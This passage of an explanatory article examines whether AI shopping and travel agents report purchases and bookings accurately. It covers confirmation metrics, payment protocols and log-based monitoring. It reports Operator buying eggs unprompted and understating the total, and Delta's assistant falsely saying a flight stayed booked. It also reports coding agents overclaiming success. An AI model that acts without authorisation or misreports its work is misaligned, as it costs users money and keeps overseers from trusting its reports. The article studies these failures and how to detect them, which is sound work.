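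If the agent reaches the order button itself, it should stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator says that it has selected all the emails under a Gmail label and is about to delete them, then asks whether to proceed. A user who answers yes is trusting the agent's claim that it selected the right emails. Asking "I'm about to order size 42 for $80. Shall I go ahead?" likewise protects the user only if the basket matches the description or the user checks the basket.

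Operator also required the user to watch it work on some sites, with email as the main example. This watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent turned watch mode on in sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and left it on for the rest of the run. A shoe shop might not trigger it. Watch mode is better for catching a wrong click than a false success message on the page, because the user sees the same message as the agent.

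After the purchase, the agent reports that it has bought the shoes. ChatGPT agent could include source links or screenshots. The chat, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them. A screenshot of the order page is useful evidence, though it shows only what the shop displayed.

A screenshot may also be more reliable than an order number the agent has copied. In one of OpenAI's tests, Operator had to find the genome of an Ebola virus and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right sequence, because it misread or miscounted the letters. It had similar trouble with other random-looking strings. Order numbers are much shorter, and newer models probably read better, but one wrong digit could stop a customer from tracing a purchase.

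### How often the agents ask

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts that resembled likely user tasks, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
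- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

With only 100 prompts, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

OpenAI says that confirmation requests reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90%. The card doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure seems to assume very attentive users. Let r be confirmation recall, the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asks, and let u be the share of mistakes that users catch when asked. If mistakes are equally common whether or not the agent asks, then

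share of mistakes prevented = r × u

OpenAI measured r, the rate at which Operator asks for confirmation when it should, at 92%. At that rate, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about to prevent 90% of all mistakes. If they caught only half, confirmation requests would prevent 46% of all mistakes.

The 92% is an average over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI later published similar figures for other models. The table includes results from an addendum on a newer version of Operator by OpenAI (2025) and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026):

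| Product or model | All actions that need confirmation | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator, based on o3 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
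| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. Small differences between rows also mean little, since the ChatGPT agent card gives the two versions of Operator 90.8% and 92.1%, while OpenAI had earlier reported 92% and 94%. The overall score therefore shows no clear improvement between January 2025 and April 2026.

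The perfect scores for financial transactions don't prove that an agent will always ask. The original test, which OpenAI reran for the o3 version of Operator, had 607 tasks in 20 categories, or about 30 per category if they were spread evenly. An agent that asked in all 30 could still fail to ask in up to about 10% of similar cases.

Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon stop reading the questions, which would lower u.

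Harder tests produced less reassuring results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe route to completion. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the written policy that tells the model when to ask:

| Rate of unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
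|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 7.4% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke errors, so the rates don't predict how often a customer will face an unapproved purchase. But they show that instructions can strongly affect whether a model asks for confirmation, especially with Sol. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can set their own confirmation policy, so another company's product may ask less often than ChatGPT, even with the same model.

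### Why these figures don't measure the final report

To measure confirmation recall, a tester needs to know only whether an action required approval and whether the agent asked for it beforehand. Finding false completion claims also requires the agent's final message and the end state.

Confirmation recall measures how often an agent asks before actions that need approval, not how accurately it reports the outcome. An agent that asked before every purchase would have a recall of 100%, even if it told the user "Your shoes are on the way" every time the payment was declined. Recall would be zero for an agent that bought without asking, then checked the order history and reported each outcome accurately.

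OpenAI's other computer-use figures also don't measure whether the agent reports its actions accurately. The 13 errors on 100 prompts were harmful actions, but an agent may take a harmful action, such as making an unauthorised purchase, and still report it truthfully. The ChatGPT agent card includes a hallucination rate of 7.9% on SimpleQA, but this test consists of about 4,000 factual questions and doesn't cover the agent's reports of its own actions.

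OpenAI's coding honesty tests come closer, but OpenAI published only the ratio between Astra's and Sol's rates. In another experiment, OpenAI had both models write a new final turn for 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI gives "overclaiming success" as one example of such misbehaviour, but the totals also include other kinds. Neither the tests nor the experiment is evidence about purchases.

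OpenAI could measure false claims with a fairly small change to its confirmation test. When the agent asks for approval, the test could automatically give it, let the run finish in a test shop, and compare the agent's message with the shop's records. Some payments would have to fail, so that the test also measured what the agent says when an approved order doesn't go through.

### The US$31 eggs

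A February 2025 Washington Post column, republished by the NZ Herald, describes a real purchase that went wrong. The columnist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and signed in to grocery services with credit cards on file so that it could search them.

Operator found eggs for US$5.99 on one site, but the site had a US$20 minimum order. The columnist told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to searching Instacart instead, and the columnist walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the columnist's credit card app reported a purchase.

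| Charge | US$ |
|---|---|
| One dozen eggs | 13.19 |
| Delivery | 7.99 |
| Service fees | 4.00 |
| Tip | 3.00 |
| Priority fee | 3.00 |
| Bag fee | 0.25 |
| Total | 31.43 |

Operator reported a total of US$19.68. The columnist suspected that Instacart's checkout screen had hidden some of the fees. That may partly explain the total, but no combination of the listed charges adds up to it. The screen may have shown estimates that later changed, or Operator may have misread a number.

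The agent bought eggs when the columnist had asked it only to search for them, and it reported a total that was US$11.75 too low. A fair assessment would record both the unauthorised purchase and the false price. A study that checked only whether the agent's claim to have bought eggs was true would find nothing wrong, because the order existed.

The case also shows a weakness in takeover. The columnist typed the password, which kept it from the model, but the signed-in account let Operator use a saved card. Operator could therefore spend money without reaching a step that required payment details. Watch mode didn't prevent the purchase either, because Operator continued after the columnist left.

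OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements for transactions. The o3 version released that May asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's test, which is consistent with an improvement but doesn't rule out the same mistake.

When the columnist asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, it reported one for US$13 a month, but the provider's page said "-US$13", meaning US$13 less than the columnist's current bill of US$68. The columnist noticed the minus sign in Operator's browser window. If Operator had asked for approval to switch to a US$13 plan, a user who read only the question might have agreed without knowing the real price.

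When the columnist asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the correct total. It also found that the price would rise by US$16 after an introductory period, which would more than cancel the saving. Its first report had missed this increase.

### What replaced ChatGPT agent

OpenAI still offered agent mode on its paid plans in June 2026 but had withdrawn it by September. Operator's website had already closed. The replacement, ChatGPT Work, lets users "approve important actions", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

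Work's cloud browser was initially a step backwards for shopping. In July, OpenAI said that the browser could use only public pages and that a task would stop if a site required a login or payment. Any claim at that point that the cloud browser itself had paid for something would have been false. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't get past the login.

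OpenAI had added sign-in by August, but it didn't always work. The MacStories reviewer couldn't use the feature in Safari on a Mac, and sometimes couldn't take over because the interface froze or the login panel never appeared. Sign-in worked better on an iPhone, where the agent signed in to two sites and retrieved the requested data. The reviewer was testing logins and lookups, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately the agent reports a purchase.

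By autumn, ChatGPT could take a purchase further. To buy the shoes, the user would first allow ChatGPT to visit the shop, then enter a username and password in a secure form. OpenAI says that the model can't see these credentials, and that a second model checks the sign-in request for phishing. The session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Permission to visit the shop doesn't include permission to buy, so ChatGPT should still ask in the chat before paying. Some sites block the agent or don't support the final step, so the user may have to finish the purchase.

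Unlike watch mode, which required the user to stay, a cloud browser task can continue while the user is away, so it is more important to read the confirmation request carefully. In July, OpenAI advised users to check the website, the item, the date, any price or account changes, and the action ChatGPT was about to take. A user who approves an order from a phone may see only ChatGPT's description of the basket, but can ask for a link to the live browser.

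The evidence that OpenAI tells users to check can also mislead them. The July help page listed a known problem in which the final screenshot could be blank even though the task had finished. OpenAI advised users to look at the linked source or result before trying again, which is good advice for purchases because a second attempt could place a duplicate order. On iPhones and iPads, a task could also appear to have paused after the user approved an action.

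The desktop app makes ChatGPT's work easier to follow. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page. *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, also from OpenAI, describes a "Sources" view that lists ChatGPT's activity by website, along with the tools it used. The view helps a user reconstruct what ChatGPT did in the shop, but it doesn't show whether the shop later accepted the payment.

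Work was still OpenAI's current product in late 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* announce GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for computer use and other tasks in Work, above an entry dated 23 October.

### Booking a flight with Google's and Meta's agents

In November 2026, after United Airlines announced that it would block AI agents from booking flights for customers, the travel magazine Afar tested two rival products. The reviewer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington, D.C. area to Cancún, specifying dates and baggage rules. The agent took 21 minutes to find a US$767 JetBlue flight. It stopped at the passenger form, filled it in with details the reviewer supplied in the chat, and asked for confirmation before buying the ticket.

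Google's AI Mode, a search tool that leaves the booking to the user, took less than ten seconds to find a flight US$138 cheaper than the JetBlue flight Gemini asked about. Gemini's question may have described the JetBlue flight accurately, but a user who answered yes would have paid more than necessary. Users can reject a purchase when asked to confirm it, but they can't see from the request what the agent failed to find.

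Meta's Muse agent found the cheaper fare in three minutes. It explained the trade-offs between a tight layover and more beach time, then asked whether the reviewer was ready to book and, if so, requested passport, contact and frequent-flier details. The payment company Stripe would handle the checkout, so the AI would not see the card number directly.

Both agents asked before buying, as OpenAI's products should. But Afar doesn't describe a completed booking with either one, so its test doesn't show how accurately they report the outcome. The article says Anthropic's and Perplexity's agents also click through the same websites a customer would use, but it doesn't test how they ask for approval or report a purchase.

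None of the three press tests describes an agent that reported a nonexistent booking or shopping cart. This is weak evidence that such reports are rare, because only the Washington Post columnist followed any transactions to completion. The columnist also used Operator to book a restaurant table and change a Facebook privacy setting, and reports that both tasks succeeded.

Delta and Southwest let approved agents help travellers find or book flights, but travellers must sign in and finish the checkout directly with the airline. Travellers therefore don't have to rely on the agent's closing message to learn whether the booking went through.

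## Confirmation from the merchant's or website's own records

A company's own record of a purchase is better evidence than an agent's report, because the agent did not write the record and the company uses it to decide what the customer receives. A shop, for example, ships what is in its order system, regardless of what the agent reported. Much of this advantage disappears if the user sees only the agent's copy of the record, since an agent can misread an order number or make one up. Users can avoid relying on that copy by reading the confirmation email or checking their account themselves.

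Suppose an agent reports that it has bought a pair of shoes in size 42 for $80, or a plane ticket. The user might find any of these records:

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order number on the final page | The site displayed a confirmation | Whether the shop stored the order, and whether the agent copied the number correctly |
| Confirmation email | The shop's system generated a message about an order for this customer | Whether the shop has accepted the order or only received it |
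| Card charge | The bank approved $80 for this shop | Which shoes, and whether an order exists |
| Order entry in the account | The shop holds an order with these items and this address | Whether the shoes will arrive |
| Airline ticket number | The airline issued a ticket | Whether the dates are right, and whether the ticket is still valid |

For a shop purchase, the account entry is usually the most useful of these. It shows the size and quantity, and the site has to fetch it from storage after the purchase. The final page appears during the purchase and, like BreakingWeb's forged success messages, may not match what the shop has stored. The card charge comes from a different company, so it is a good check that money moved, but it doesn't show which size was bought. For flights, a booking reference is weaker evidence than a ticket number, because a reservation can exist before the airline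 has issued a ticket.

### Order updates in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

An agent that clicks through a shop's website has to read these records off the screen. Purchase protocols let the shop send them as structured data instead. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, ChatGPT and the shop exchange messages directly. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out the steps:

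1. ChatGPT sends the shop the items and, if it has one, the delivery address. The shop returns a checkout session with prices, tax, delivery options and any errors, such as an item being out of stock.
2. If the user changes the address or delivery option, the shop returns the whole basket again with new totals.
3. The user clicks "Buy", and ChatGPT sends a token that stands for the payment method.
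4. The shop charges the payment through its own processor and accepts or declines the order.
5. The shop returns the result. A completed order has an ID and a link to an order page, which the customer can open with at most an email address.
6. The shop sends ChatGPT further messages, called webhooks, when it creates the order and whenever the order changes.

The shop also has to break down the price in a fixed way:

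total = items − item discounts − other discounts + delivery + tax + fees

When Operator bought the eggs and reported too low a total, it had to find the fees on a checkout screen. With this protocol, the shop would have sent it the fees as separate amounts.

Each order update carries one of six statuses: created, manual review, confirmed, canceled, shipped or fulfilled. An agent that writes "your shoes are on the way" when the status is "created" is claiming too much, since the shop may still review and cancel the order. Updates also list refunds, with the amount and whether the money went to the original payment method or to store credit.

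The protocol also reduces the risk of buying something twice. If the connection fails just after ChatGPT sends the payment, ChatGPT can retrieve the session's current state from the shop. It can also resend the request with the same identifying key, which should let the shop recognise the repeat and not create a second order.

One weak point is that the specification makes the order record optional in the shop's reply to a payment. Its example of a successful purchase has the status "completed" but no order ID or link. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* is stricter and tells shops to test before launch that a completed purchase returns the final order and that the updates carry valid signatures.

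Those signatures let OpenAI detect a forged or altered update. They would be less convincing to an outsider in a dispute, because the shop signs with a key that OpenAI supplied. Anyone who holds the key, including OpenAI, could produce the same signature.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol works alongside the Universal Commerce Protocol, whose *Schema Reference* (2026) also requires an ID and a link in every order record. The shop software company Shopify sends updates in this format when an agent places an order, when the order changes and when someone deletes it. But the developer has to arrange these updates with Shopify, because Shopify ignores the field an agent could use to request them automatically. Without that arrangement, an agent would have to open the order link to learn that a shop had cancelled an order.

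### Signed receipts in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It handles permission and payment, and leaves catalogues and baskets to a commerce protocol. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop a web page from slipping instructions to a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore treats every language model involved, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker.

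When the user is present, a purchase runs as follows, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The shop signs a description of the checkout, including the items and the price.
2. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a piece of software that contains no language model. This shows the user the purchase and asks for approval, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs two approvals, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the shop and the Payment Mandate is for the payment companies.
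4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks that the user approved the same checkout that it signed, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor signs a Payment Receipt, and the shop signs a Checkout Receipt.

Hashes tie the documents together. The mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed checkout, and the receipt contains a hash of the mandate:

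checkout_hash = H(signed checkout)

reference = H(Checkout Mandate)

If anyone changes the shoe size after the user approves the shoes, the first hash no longer matches. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute both hashes and confirm that the approval and the receipt belong to the same order.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives the receipt only two statuses, Success and Error. A Success receipt must contain an order ID, and an Error receipt must contain an error code. The shop must return a receipt even when it rejects the purchase, so if the agent then tells the user that the purchase succeeded, a signed receipt in the agent's own system contradicts the claim.

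*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, from AP2, has the shop send the Checkout Receipt to the shopping agent, so the user may never see it. The Payment Receipt goes to the agent, the company that holds the payment details and, where relevant, the card network. AP2 requires software to protect the receipts from tampering by the agent's language model. This rule is meant to prevent double purchases, and an agent could still hold an unaltered Error receipt and write "I've ordered your shoes". A product built on AP2 would avoid this by displaying the status and order ID directly from the receipt instead of using the model's description.

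A user can also approve limits in advance and leave before the purchase. In one of AP2's examples, the agent may buy one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. The shop must check the order against these limits and refuse a basket with both pairs of shoes. The agent may not use the same permission for another purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt.

### A live flight booking with Verifiable Intent

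Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 as a way to prove what a user authorised. Mastercard maintains the specification, which is still a draft. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) builds the proof in layers, each of which names the key that must sign the next:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that provides the payment credential | The user's identity, the last digits of the card and the key on the user's device | About a year |
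| 2, user present | The user's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | Limits such as a price range and approved shops, and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final payment for the card network and the final basket for the shop | About 5 minutes |

In November 2026, The Paypers, a payments news site, reported a live booking that used the system. Travel agent software from Booked AI found a fare on a major international airline through the travel technology company Travelport, and the customer confirmed the flight and price in the chat. Mastercard's payment service then paid with a token, while another company, Basis Theory, stored the card details where the agent couldn't see them. Verifiable Intent linked the customer's approval to the payment, and the payment would not have gone ahead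 if the details had differed. Once the payment was authorised, Travelport's and the airline's systems issued the ticket.

This goes further than Afar's tests of Google's and Meta's agents, which ended without a completed booking. But it is one successful transaction by companies that sell the technology, and The Paypers doesn't identify the airline or the confirmation the customer received.

Payment came before ticketing in this sequence, so in a similar booking the payment could succeed and the ticketing could fail. The customer would then have a valid approval and a card charge but no seat. None of the layers in Verifiable Intent is a statement by the airline that it has issued a ticket, so the customer needs the ticket number to confirm this.

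### Accurate records of the wrong purchase

Even complete records can describe something the user didn't want. In Mastercard's draft, software enforces the amount, payee and shop, but the product name, brand, colour and size are only informational. An agent could therefore buy the wrong size at the right shop for the right price and still pass these checks. A list of allowed items could prevent this, but only if the shop gives each size its own item number and the list contains the right one.

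The agent can also make a mistake earlier, when it turns the user's request into a mandate. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate and the trusted surface displays it. If the agent enters the wrong flight date and the user approves it without noticing, every later signature will be valid and every hash will match. The records would show that the user approved that date, which could make it harder to get the money back.

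In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, from The Conversation, 2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a login permission that the user granted weeks earlier, and it couldn't see the new instruction.

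AP2 offers a partial answer, because a shop that follows it must refuse an order without a suitable mandate. An ordinary shop does not make that check when a browser agent pays with a saved card, and most agents tested in research work through ordinary web pages. Luitel argues that the evidence has to connect the user's account, the agent and the specific task across all the companies involved. A bill introduced by US Senator Mark Warner in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel reads the bill as not expressly requiring companies to link those records.

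Mastercard is more optimistic. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promises an audit trail that will let all parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". However, the draft specification and AP2 both leave dispute resolution out of scope. They can supply evidence of what the user approved, but they don't settle who pays when that differs from what the user wanted.

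Confirmation of a purchase does not confirm delivery. AP2's Checkout Receipt records whether the shop accepted the purchase and has no status for what happens afterwards. The Agentic Commerce Protocol has later statuses, such as "shipped" and "fulfilled", but the shop reports these itself. They are good evidence that the shop believes it has sent the order, though the customer still has to check that it arrived.

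### Partner apps and United's block

In March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was moving Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT, into partner companies' apps. The move affects who issues the purchase confirmation and who sees it first. The news site Dagens, which relayed the report, says the difficulty of handling payments, cancellations, refunds and complaints may have been one reason. OpenAI's published specification still describes checkout inside ChatGPT.

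For goods, the move mainly changes who displays the confirmation. Under Instant Checkout, the shop already took the payment and created the order, and ChatGPT displayed the result. After the move, the partner's app takes the order and displays the confirmation, so the user can read it without going through ChatGPT.

For a hotel room, the partner may be an online travel agency, an intermediary responsible for the accuracy of the booking. Its confirmation shows that the agency has accepted the booking, but the hotel keeps a separate record, so a traveller who wants to be sure of the room might need to ask the hotel.

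In November, United Airlines announced a block on AI booking agents. United issues the ticket either way, but if travellers complete the purchase themselves, the confirmation page and email go straight to them, with no agent to misreport the result. The block also gives travellers a reason to doubt any browser agent that claims to have booked a United flight. Afar suggests that other airlines could follow, pushing travellers towards approved partners or the airlines' own AI tools.

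### The flight home on Delta

An airline's own assistant can also misreport what the airline has done. In August 2026, a Delta passenger posted screenshots of a chat with Delta Concierge, the AI assistant in the airline's app. According to a reconstruction by the travel blog View from the Wing (2026), the passenger had used frequent-flier miles to book a round trip between New York and Los Angeles and wanted to cancel only the outbound flight. Concierge replied that it had cancelled that flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked".

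Delta's refund record listed both flights and showed a refund of all 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes, which is consistent with cancellation of the whole trip. According to the passenger, Delta's reservations staff said they couldn't restore the flight home, and a new one-way ticket would cost almost twice as much.

The blog's explanation is an informed guess. A round trip can be a single ticket with two parts, and keeping one part may require the airline to reissue the ticket at a new price. Concierge may have sent an instruction to cancel the whole ticket, or Delta's systems may have processed its instruction that way. The assistant may then have described what the passenger had asked for without checking the result. The screenshots don't show what Delta's systems sent back to Concierge, so they don't establish whether the assistant received misleading information, failed to check the result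 or contradicted information it had received.

The evidence comes from one passenger, and View from the Wing quotes no reply from Delta. Concierge also differs from a browser agent because it has tools connected to the airline's reservations. The error is more striking because the assistant had that access and worked for the company that held the ticket. The chat message and the refund record both came from Delta, but only the refund record showed what had happened to the miles.

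The refund record also showed "null" instead of a refund number. A passenger in this position would do best to open the trip in the app and check for a valid ticket for the flight home, ideally while Delta's staff could still undo the cancellation. Delta could run the same check automatically before Concierge replies. It could also quote the price of keeping one flight and ask for approval before refunding anything.

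View from the Wing compares the case with an earlier one in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, although the airline had tried to distance itself from the error. Delta's passenger had a written statement from the airline's own assistant. If an independent browser agent had made the same mistake, the passenger's claim against Delta would have been weaker, because the false statement would have come from another company's product.

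## What usage logs can show about false claims

The Delta passenger's chat ended with a reassuring message about the flight home, but the refund record showed refunds for both flights. Anyone who read only the chat would probably have counted it as a success. Companies that run agents hold millions of such conversations, but estimates of how often agents fail their users could miss cases like this one if they rely on the chats alone.

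### From few complaints to few failures

The inference from usage logs runs as follows:

1. If an agent falsely reports that a task is done, the user will find out.
2. A user who finds out will complain where the developer can see it.
3. The logs contain few complaints and little visible harm.
4. So agents seldom make false reports.

A developer can check the third premise by reading the logs, but the first two determine what the number of complaints means. Let q be the false share of claims, d the share of false claims that users discover, and r the share of discoveries that they report in the log. If nobody complains by mistake, then

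complaints per completion claim = q × d × r

Suppose a log contains 1,000 "done" reports and ten complaints. The same log could result from different rates of false reports. If users discover every false report and complain about it, ten reports were false, or 1%. If users discover half of the false reports and mention one in five of those to the agent, 100 were false, or 10%.

### After the conversation ends

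In the return errand, the log contains the user's instruction, the agent's clicks, its closing message, and perhaps the pages it saw, but not the shop's database. If the shop displayed "Return request received" without storing anything, the log contains at most the same misleading page, so an analyst or judge model reading it has no better evidence than the agent had.

The user then waits for a refund. When none arrives after two weeks, they may well contact the shop, and may blame it for losing the return. None of this appears in the chat. Other failures can stay hidden for much longer. If an agent wrongly reports that it has turned off a data-sharing setting or backed up a folder, the user may have no reason to check until something goes wrong.

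People also differ in how much feedback they give. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, managers had slightly more sessions with firm evidence of success than software engineers did. Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Novices were more likely to give up. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A user can give up without complaining, so a count of complaints could underrepresent the people who got the least help.

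### What the logs do capture

Users easily notice some failures, such as an order of shoes that never arrives or a restaurant reservation that was never made. For purchases and bookings, d is probably close to 1, so the absence of complaints is better evidence that the agent completed the task than it is for settings or files.

Many of these users will also return to the agent, if only to ask it to fix the problem. A developer that can link a user's conversations could find these return visits. OpenAI already tests new models on past conversations in which users flagged factual errors, although it cautions that these conversations are especially error-prone and not representative. They also include only errors that a user noticed.

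IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a monitoring system for five months on tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with other incidents that they hadn't reported despite having an internal channel for doing so. This suggests that reading logs reveals more incidents than counting complaints, but it doesn't establish that the monitor found everything, because employees and the monitor could both overlook a failure that left no sign in the run.

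Logs are most useful when they include what the agent's tools returned. If a log shows "Choose a refund method" in red just before the agent says "I've filed your return", a reader can spot the mismatch without a complaint from the user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In what they call "calculator hacking", a model used its browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The conversation contained both the tool call and the misleading answer, so an automated audit could detect the problem.

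In a separate analysis of 8,600 coding-agent sessions, a judge model looked for reports that made the work seem more complete or better verified than the transcript supported. It found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions in the public part of the collection. In one session, a planning tool returned sixteen empty answers, but the agent recorded sixteen decisions as the user's. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In another session, the agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the link was on a page behind a login that the agent couldn't pass.

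The researchers could not always judge how serious a problem was without the full codebase, and sometimes they had to rely on the user's reaction alone. Some sessions ended early, and some users took back their complaints. Omitted bad news was also harder to detect than false statements. A review like this can find contradicted and unchecked claims but will usually miss those that rest on a convincing success message.

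#### Ordinary use is easier than a benchmark

Researchers built faults into benchmarks such as BreakingWeb to make agents fail, so false claims are probably less common in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this view. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from customers who build on its models and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Restaurant reservations were among the small, well-defined tasks in which agents had little autonomy.

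These figures are reassuring about typical actions, but they don't describe whole tasks. If an agent made 124 harmless calls and then placed an order in every run, only 0.8% of its actions would be irreversible. The 73% is also an upper estimate, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Supervision catches some mistakes before they reach the user's account. Confirmation requests let a user reject an incorrect shopping basket, and experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But confirmations and interruptions happen before or during the work, so they don't check the agent's final report.

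For some tasks, a lack of complaints is reasonable evidence that an agent makes few false claims. If an agent books restaurant tables and very few users report problems, even though reporting is easy, then it probably doesn't claim many bookings it didn't make. The same lack of reports would be weak evidence for an agent that changes privacy settings, because users may not notice when a setting hasn't changed.

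### What the developers' studies measured

Developers have published several large studies of real use, but none systematically compared agents' reports with the records of a shop, airline or other outside organisation.

| Study | Material | What it measured | Was success verified outside the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls by customers' agents | Length of turns, interruptions, autonomy, risk | No. Claude classified actions from their context |
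| Anthropic, June 2026 | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions | Who made the decisions, and whether the session succeeded | No. Tests and saved code in the session counted as evidence |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations | Rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour | No. A model graded the responses |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, from IT Brief UK | Tens of millions of coding runs | Alerts at different levels of severity | Only in part. Staff reviewed alerts, and OpenAI compared them with employees' reports |

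In its February study, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged whether those tasks had succeeded. For customers' agents, Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it couldn't follow a task from instruction to final message. One group of agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, and Anthropic says it has "no way to determine" whether the trades Claude orders take place.

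The June study comes closer to checking results. A model first judged from the transcript whether the user had succeeded. To count as a "verified" success, a session also needed at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or explicit confirmation from the user. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28–33% were verified successes.

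The gap between those figures isn't a rate of false claims, because the larger figure includes partial successes and many sessions may have succeeded without a test or confirmation from the user. A passing test is good evidence because its result doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. User confirmation is weaker evidence, since a user who believes a false report might thank the agent. Anthropic writes, "We do not observe users' real-world outcomes".

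Logs of coding sessions also give an analyst more evidence for checking an agent's claims than logs of shopping sessions do. Tests run inside the session, while an order confirmation may arrive in an inbox that the agent never opens.

#### A rate per turn is not a rate per claim

Williams and colleagues came closest to counting false claims in real use. They tested their forecasts of how a new model would behave against real ChatGPT conversations. One of their categories covers responses in which the model claims to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so. GPT-5 graded the responses and flagged 259 of this kind per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and 256 for GPT-5.2.

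That is about one turn in 390, but the share of completion claims that are false could be higher, because most turns in a chat may not report completed work. If one turn in five contained a completion claim, and all the flagged responses were false completion claims, about 1.3% of claims would be false. If only one turn in fifty contained a claim, the share would be 13%. The published rate isn't enough to tell which figure is closer.

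The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 281 per 100,000, close to the measured 259. This supports the forecasting method but doesn't show that the grader was right, because the same grader produced both numbers. The grader read the conversation and, for this category, the model's reasoning, but it couldn't look up an order. The sample also left out business accounts, the coding product Codex, companies building on OpenAI's models, and conversations with file attachments, so the rate may not apply to computer-use agents.

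OpenAI's internal monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of runs in five months, many of them from deliberate tests by its own staff. This count is little evidence of how common false completion claims are, because OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 report lists overclaiming success as an example of behaviour that is usually low in severity.

### Auditing 300 "done" reports

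A much smaller study could answer the question directly if it used the right records. The auditor would:

1. List every run in a given period that ended with a completion claim, whether or not the user complained.
2. Draw n of them at random.
3. Write down what each message claimed, such as "I ordered the shoes in size 42".
4. Obtain the shop's or airline's own record and compare it with the claim.

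Suppose none of the n claims turns out to be false. If the true false share is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

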